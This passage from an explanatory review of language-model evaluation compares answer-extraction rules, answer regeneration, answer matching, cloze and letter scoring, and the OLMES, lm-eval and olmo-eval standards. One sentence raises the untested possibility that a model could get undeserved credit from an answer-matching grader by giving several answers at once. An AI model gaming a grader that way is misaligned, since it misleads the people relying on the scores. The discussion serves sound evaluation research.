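| lm-eval's own rule for this benchmark | 72.1% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Answer regeneration | 77.0% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

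Jo and colleagues carried the first three rules over from their MMLU test, so some of the spread comes from using them on a benchmark they don't fit. The failures they describe are ordinary, though. Models put the answer in a box meant for mathematics, or gave the option's text instead of its letter. In one reply, the last-letter rule picked up a "C" that was a unit in an option's text. When a question asks which statement is *not* correct, a rule may pick up a true statement that the model called correct while reasoning.

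Jo and colleagues propose answer regeneration, in which the evaluator gives the model its original prompt and whole reply, adds "Answer:", and runs it once more with reasoning switched off. This avoids having to search the reasoning for the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can then compare the probabilities of the options, which is likelihood scoring with the reasoning in the prompt. On MMLU, answer regeneration beat the best extraction rule for every model, by 1.2 to 5.0 points.

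Some of that gain may not come from better extraction. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies reached the 4,096-token limit before the reasoning was finished, and regeneration gets an answer from those too. For four of the five models, getting all the unfinished replies right could account for the whole gain. Qwen3-32B is the exception. Only 2.8% of its replies were unfinished, and the best rule already got 37% of those right, so they can account for at most 1.8 points of its 5.0-point gain. Jo and colleagues also hand-labelled 300 replies on which the methods disagreed, and regeneration matched the human labels far more often than the rules did. That is better evidence than the other result they stress, that regeneration ranks larger Qwen models above smaller ones, because a method can produce the expected ranking for reasons other than accurate extraction.

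Verma generated one set of Qwen3-8B replies to GSM8K questions and scored the same text with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which matched phrases such as "final answer" or an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Extraction alone therefore moved the score by more than 35 points. GSM8K answers can be any number, so the test doesn't show how large the effect would be with four lettered options.

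Another way to avoid searching the reply for a letter is to keep the options but remove their letters. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) marks each option with a dash and asks for the full answer. A small model that measures similarity of meaning then matches the reply to the closest option, so a reply such as "The answer is obsidian" would be acceptable. Across 13 models and five benchmarks, this cut the variance between option orders to about a third and slightly lowered average accuracy. It also made it harder for models to copy a pattern from the solved examples. When the questions were made of random words and the correct answer was always in the same position, including in the examples, some models scored above 95% with letters, but several fell to near 25% with dashes.

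### Leaving out the options

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) goes further and drops the options. The model answers the question in its own words, and a second model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. The second model only has to recognise a paraphrase, not solve the question.

They tested the idea on hard problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, because a program can check free answers there. Using replies from Qwen2.5-7B, they measured how well each method's marks agreed with the program's, question by question. Their measure, Scott's π, corrects for agreement by chance:

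π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for marks that agree no more often than chance.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 as grader | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B as grader | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
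| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because picking the right option doesn't reliably show that the model can produce the answer unaided, not because the method marks choices wrongly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the question right only when it saw the options. Cloze scoring did worst even though it also hides the options. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves no room for reasoning.

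On MMLU-Pro and the hardest part of GPQA, where no program can check the answers, people graded the replies by hand. Recent models used to match replies to the reference answers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the ranking of some models and lowered scores on the GPQA questions by more than 20 points. Answer matching didn't cost more overall, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to compare.

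But many questions don't work without their options. "Which of these is an igneous rock?" has dozens of right answers, and a matcher with "obsidian" as its reference should reject "basalt", even though it is also correct. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the questions for reasons like this, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics.

The grader can also fail. Jo and colleagues had several models grade replies to TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, against reference answers. The same Qwen3-32B replies scored 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as grader, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B and 93.9% with the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Even a generally capable model therefore needs checking against human marks before anyone relies on it as a grader. Chandak and colleagues' checks of their matcher gave good results, but they didn't test whether a model could get undeserved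 credit from it, for instance by giving several answers at once.

### Likelihood as a cheap stand-in during training

Generation is slow, which matters most to developers who test a model many times during training. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, therefore converted four generative benchmarks into multiple choice by adding wrong answers, and scored the answer texts with the length-normalised cloze method. They ran both versions on successive checkpoints of eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

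Within a model, the two scores largely rose and fell together, with an average correlation across models of 0.71 for GSM8K, 0.86 for writing code, and 0.87 for both TriviaQA and reading comprehension. Likelihood scoring was more than 35 times faster on average. For code, it cut the time per checkpoint from almost two hours to about a minute.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because most abilities improve together during training. Scores on MMLU, a different benchmark, correlated with scores on generated TriviaQA answers almost as strongly (0.85) as scores on the converted version of TriviaQA did. Including the wrong answers in the scoring does matter, however. When Hangya and colleagues scored only the correct answer's log-likelihood, the correlation for TriviaQA was −0.58, so the measure tended to fall as the model's written answers improved.

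They recommend running the generative version occasionally as well. A linear fit to three earlier checkpoints with both kinds of score predicted the next generative score with an average error of at most 5.4 points. That is accurate enough to follow a training run but not to choose between two models a few points apart.

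## Standard rules for scoring: OLMES, lm-eval and later tests of their choices

Before OLMES, published ARC-Challenge scores for Meta's base model Llama 2 13B ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. Gu and colleagues collected scores like these to show why readers can't compare models across papers. Here are some of them, with the result under OLMES in the last row:

| Source | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Solved examples | Scoring |
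|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B paper | 48.8% | – | 0 | Probably cloze |
| Llama 2 paper | 49.4% | – | 0 | Cloze, per character |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 59.4% | 60.2% | 25 | Cloze, per character |
| Llama 3 model card | 67.6% | 78.6% | 25 | Letters |
| OLMES | 67.3% | 79.3% | 5 | Letters |

The two models score about the same on the leaderboard, but Llama 3 8B is 11 points ahead on Meta's model card. Both sources call the test 25-shot ARC-Challenge (the prompt contains 25 solved examples), even though one used cloze scoring and the other used answer letters.

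### What OLMES fixes

OLMES comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and is meant for base models. It sets these rules:

- **Benchmarks:** ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, BoolQ (yes/no questions), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande.
- **Questions:** The test set if its answers are public, otherwise the validation set. If a set has more than 1,500 questions, evaluators use the same random 1,000, except on MMLU, where they use all 14,042.
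- **Prompt:** Fixed wording for each benchmark, usually "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it. For cloze scoring on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the prompt is plain text to be continued.
- **Solved examples:** The same five for each benchmark, picked by hand from the training set, with a balanced mix of correct letters.
- **Normalisation:** One rule per benchmark for cloze scoring.
- **Format:** Evaluators run both cloze and letter scoring and report the higher score.

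OLMES also settles details that papers rarely mention, such as whether the space before an answer counts towards its length (it does).

Gu and colleagues tested how much the remaining arbitrary choices affect scores. On three benchmarks, they gave five models slightly different prompts, replaced three of the five solved examples, or did both. No score changed by more than 2.8 points. These changes were mild, and Gu and colleagues expect larger differences from unusual answer labels or randomly drawn examples.

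### Choosing a normalisation rule

Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, under raw, per-token, per-character and PMI scoring. The table shows the rule they chose for each benchmark, how many of the 15 models scored highest with it, and how far scores fell, on average, below those from each model's best rule. WinoGrande is missing because its two options share the same continuation, so normalisation can't change the choice.

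| Benchmark | Rule | Best for | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | PMI | 10 models | 0.2 points |
| CommonsenseQA | PMI | 8 | 0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | PMI | 15 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | Per character | 13 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | Per character | 15 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | Per character | 7 | 0.4 |
| PIQA | Per character | 7 | 0.2 |
| Social IQA | Per character | 13 | 0.1 |
| BoolQ | Raw | 7 | 1.1 |

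Gu and colleagues did not always choose the rule that gave the highest score. PMI was best for eight models on MMLU, but they chose the per-character rule, which requires less computation. They also rejected per-character scoring on BoolQ, where it would have raised some models' accuracy only because "yes" is one character longer than "no", which gives it an advantage when the evaluator divides by length.

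The average losses are small, but OLMo-1B scores 4.7 points below its best on BoolQ, and Llama 3 8B scores 4.3 points below its best on CommonsenseQA. The Llama loss barely affects the reported result, because OLMES reports that model's letter score of 73.9%, which is close to its best cloze score of 74.2%. Gu and colleagues chose the rules and measured the losses on the same 15 models, so the losses could be larger for other models.

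### Why OLMES uses both formats

Models can learn to answer with letters partway through training. Gu and colleagues tracked the MMLU scores of Ai2's OLMo-7B-0424 during training. Its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. Later the cloze score levelled off and the letter score overtook it.

Finished models show a similar divide. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the nine weakest models scored between 24% and 28% with letters, about chance, but between 31% and 50% with cloze scoring. The exception was StableLM2-1.6B, which scored 50.6% with letters despite its small size. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with cloze scoring, so cloze scoring alone would make its error rate look almost five times as high.

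Reporting the higher score avoids both failures. It also helps with models that always pick the same letter. Correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the letters, so such a model scores near chance when it answers by letter, and its cloze score is usually the one reported.

But the rule can compare two models on different measurements. Ai2's original OLMo-7B and the later OLMo-7B-0424 are a good example. Here are their MMLU scores from Gu and colleagues' data:

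| | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-0424 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 40.5% | 42.4% | 1.9 points |
| Letters | 28.3% | 54.4% | 26.1 |
| OLMES (higher of the two) | 40.5% | 54.4% | 13.9 |

Ai2's blog post about the newer model announced a 24-point improvement on MMLU, but with cloze scoring there is almost no improvement. Much of the gain with letters probably comes from learning to use the format, since the older model scored close to chance with letters. The OLMES figure of 13.9 points is the difference between a letter score and a cloze score, so it doesn't measure the improvement in either score.

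The rule can also change which model is ahead. Under OLMES, which takes the higher of each model's cloze and letter scores, StableLM2-1.6B beats Falcon-7B on ARC-Challenge by 50.6% to 49.7%. Falcon leads by 2.4 points if both use cloze scoring, and StableLM2 leads by 23.4 if both use letters. The OLMES gap could be noise, since the standard error of a score near 50% on 1,172 questions is about 1.5 points. Gu and colleagues publish both sets of scores and mark which OLMES scores come from letters, so readers can redo such comparisons, which they couldn't do with only the higher scores.

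### lm-eval: defaults instead of a fixed list

EleutherAI's lm-eval leaves the choice of benchmarks to its users. Biderman and colleagues do have firm views on how to run each one, and they supply a default setup in a short configuration file. For example, these two lines are the difference between letter scoring and hybrid scoring of MMLU:

```
doc_to_choice: ["A", "B", "C", "D"]
doc_to_choice: choices
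```

The first line gives letter scoring and the second gives hybrid scoring. Each file has a version number, so a researcher can describe a setup by citing the file and the library version.

Biderman and colleagues choose defaults in this order of priority:

1. The procedure that people who train language models widely agree on.
2. A clear official implementation of the benchmark.
3. The procedure that people who evaluate models widely agree on.
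4. Their own preference among the common implementations, favouring those in papers about model training.

They put trainers first partly for practical reasons. Trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators. Many also don't release their models, so anyone comparing against a published score has to copy the setup that produced it. Trainers also tend to be the first to notice when a new generation of models needs a different kind of test.

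The drawback is that trainers have an interest in the result. Biderman and colleagues themselves call evaluations "advertisements" and suspect the developers of Mistral and Llama reported ARC scores from letter scoring without documenting it. Following such a practice by default makes new scores comparable with published ones, but it doesn't show that the practice measures models well.

Their reporting advice would help more. They ask researchers to release their evaluation code, or at least the exact prompts, and to say how much they adjusted the prompts and for which models. They also ask researchers to publish the models' outputs, so that others can apply a different scoring rule later, even if a company has withdrawn the model. They advise against copying scores from another paper without verifying that the same code produced them. Under this advice, nobody would have put the leaderboard's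 59.4% for Llama 2 13B next to the model card's 78.6% for Llama 3 8B.

lm-eval and OLMES can report different MMLU scores for identical answers. lm-eval counts every question equally, as the benchmark's official code does. OLMES averages the accuracies for the 57 subjects, so a question in a small subject counts for more than one in a large subject. Gu and colleagues argue that this better reflects the range of subjects, and Meta also averaged by subject for Llama 3.

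Biderman and colleagues say that the choice between averaging by subject and averaging by question affects results by several percentage points. In Gu and colleagues' data the largest difference is 1.6 points, for OLMo-7B-0424, which scores 54.4% by subject and 52.8% by question. That is still enough to matter in a close comparison. For example, Llama 2 13B leads this model by 1.4 points by subject and 2.7 by question.

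### Testing the choices themselves

lm-eval follows common practice deliberately. Qian and colleagues object that OLMES does much the same, choosing its rules by convention and by the accuracy they produce instead of asking which setup gives the most useful signal. This is slightly unfair, since Gu and colleagues rejected a higher score on BoolQ and used training curves to justify the two formats. But they didn't define a useful signal or measure it systematically.

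Qian and colleagues define it with three criteria, which they took from *FineWeb2* (2025), a project that built training text in many languages and used cloze scoring to test it:

- **Monotonicity:** The rank correlation between the amount of training text and the score, averaged over models.
- **Non-randomness:** The best model's final score minus the chance score, divided by the noise, which is how much scores vary over each model's last five checkpoints.
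- **Ranking consistency:** The average Kendall's τ between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out early training. τ is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.

The study evaluated 26 existing models with 2 billion parameters each, at 11 points in training, on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Each model was trained on text in only one of these languages. It then repeated the tests on three larger multilingual models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

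Besides accuracy, they tried answer probability, which is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, usually after normalisation. Suppose that training raises the probability of the correct answer, "obsidian", from 0.2% to 1.5% while "sand" stays at 1.8%. With raw cloze scoring, accuracy on this question stays at zero because "sand" is still more probable, but answer probability shows the improvement.

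To compare two options, such as cloze and letters, Qian and colleagues took pairs of setups that were otherwise identical and counted how often each option did better on a criterion. Averaged over the three criteria, the win rates were:

| Option | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 76% | 61% |
| Letter scoring | 20% | 38% |
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

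The results for small models support OLMES's use of cloze scoring, and the shift at larger scale fits its reason for adding letter scoring. Hybrid scoring, which OLMES leaves out, did best for the larger models in Norwegian. Formats could be compared only in Norwegian and Finnish.

OLMES uses PMI on three benchmarks, and the results are less favourable to that choice. In the 2B models, PMI did well at separating the best models from chance (a 66% win rate on non-randomness), but its scores rose less steadily during training (18% on monotonicity). In the larger models, its win rate on non-randomness fell to 17%. A rule that gives finished models high accuracy may therefore be a poor choice for following a model through training. However, Qian and colleagues used different languages and tasks, so this doesn't show that PMI is wrong for OpenBookQA, where it was best for all 15 of Gu and colleagues'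 models.

Two setups ranked six Norwegian training collections in largely opposite orders, with a τ of −0.6 between their final rankings. Text machine-translated from English moved from the bottom of one ranking to the top of the other. One setup combined cloze scoring with accuracy, and the other combined letter scoring with answer probability. Neither used the full combination that Qian and colleagues recommend for small models, which is cloze scoring with answer probability and per-character normalisation. The reversal doesn't show which collection is better.

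Answer probability is also an imperfect measure because it ignores the wrong answers, and a model could improve on it just by getting better at predicting the benchmark's style of writing. Hangya, Küch and Gold found in a TriviaQA test with other models that the probability of the correct answer alone can be misleading.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent way to know which setup is right, and that one meeting all three of their criteria could still measure something narrow. A setup can also do better on the criteria because of an artefact. For example, taking the best score over several prompt wordings improves non-randomness partly because a maximum is higher than an average even when answers are random. At the first checkpoint, the best accuracy was already 3.0 points above the mean. OLMES uses the higher of two format scores, which could have a similar effect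 when the two are close, though Qian and colleagues didn't test that. They call their findings on larger models suggestive because they had only three such models.

Different groups give developers similar advice. Open Evals, a team at Hugging Face, recommends cloze scoring for small experimental runs and adding letter scoring in the main training run. For models trained further after that, it recommends generative scoring.

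### From OLMES to olmo-eval

Gu and colleagues limited OLMES (2024) to multiple-choice questions. They left written answers for later, including how to extract a choice and how to split a prompt into chat messages. In June 2026, Ai2 released a successor, *olmo-eval*, which covers written answers and tasks in which a model uses tools. It is a program for testing a model repeatedly during development, and Ai2 describes it as building on OLMES.

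Test names in Ai2's *olmo-eval* include the setup. In "arc_challenge:mc:3shot", an example from Ai2's announcement, "mc" stands for multiple choice and "3shot" for three solved examples. OLMES uses five, so a score from olmo-eval isn't necessarily an OLMES score. Users can also choose how to average results. The documentation gives an example with one coding test that scores 0.80 and a group of three that score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The average is 0.575 if every test counts equally and 0.65 if the group counts as one.

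olmo-eval's biggest addition is help with noise. It gives each score a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference it can reliably tell from noise. It also compares two checkpoints question by question. Suppose one checkpoint gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the next gets 615. From the scores alone, the gain could easily be chance, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But chance is a poor explanation if the second checkpoint gained 16 questions and lost only one, while it remains plausible if the checkpoint gained 115 and lost 100.

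Generative tasks still have no shared rule for reading answers. Each task in olmo-eval has its own function for extracting an answer, and lm-eval attaches its extraction steps to individual tasks. Two laboratories can compare their scores if they run the same version of a task with the same settings, but not if each writes its own prompts and extraction rules, even when both report the result under the same benchmark name.

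Some benchmark developers now supply their own scoring rules. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical knowledge in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and generative scoring for instruction-tuned ones, and lm-eval includes both versions. This makes scores comparable within each group. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version has the same problem as OLMES's higher-score rule, because the two scores come from different measurements.
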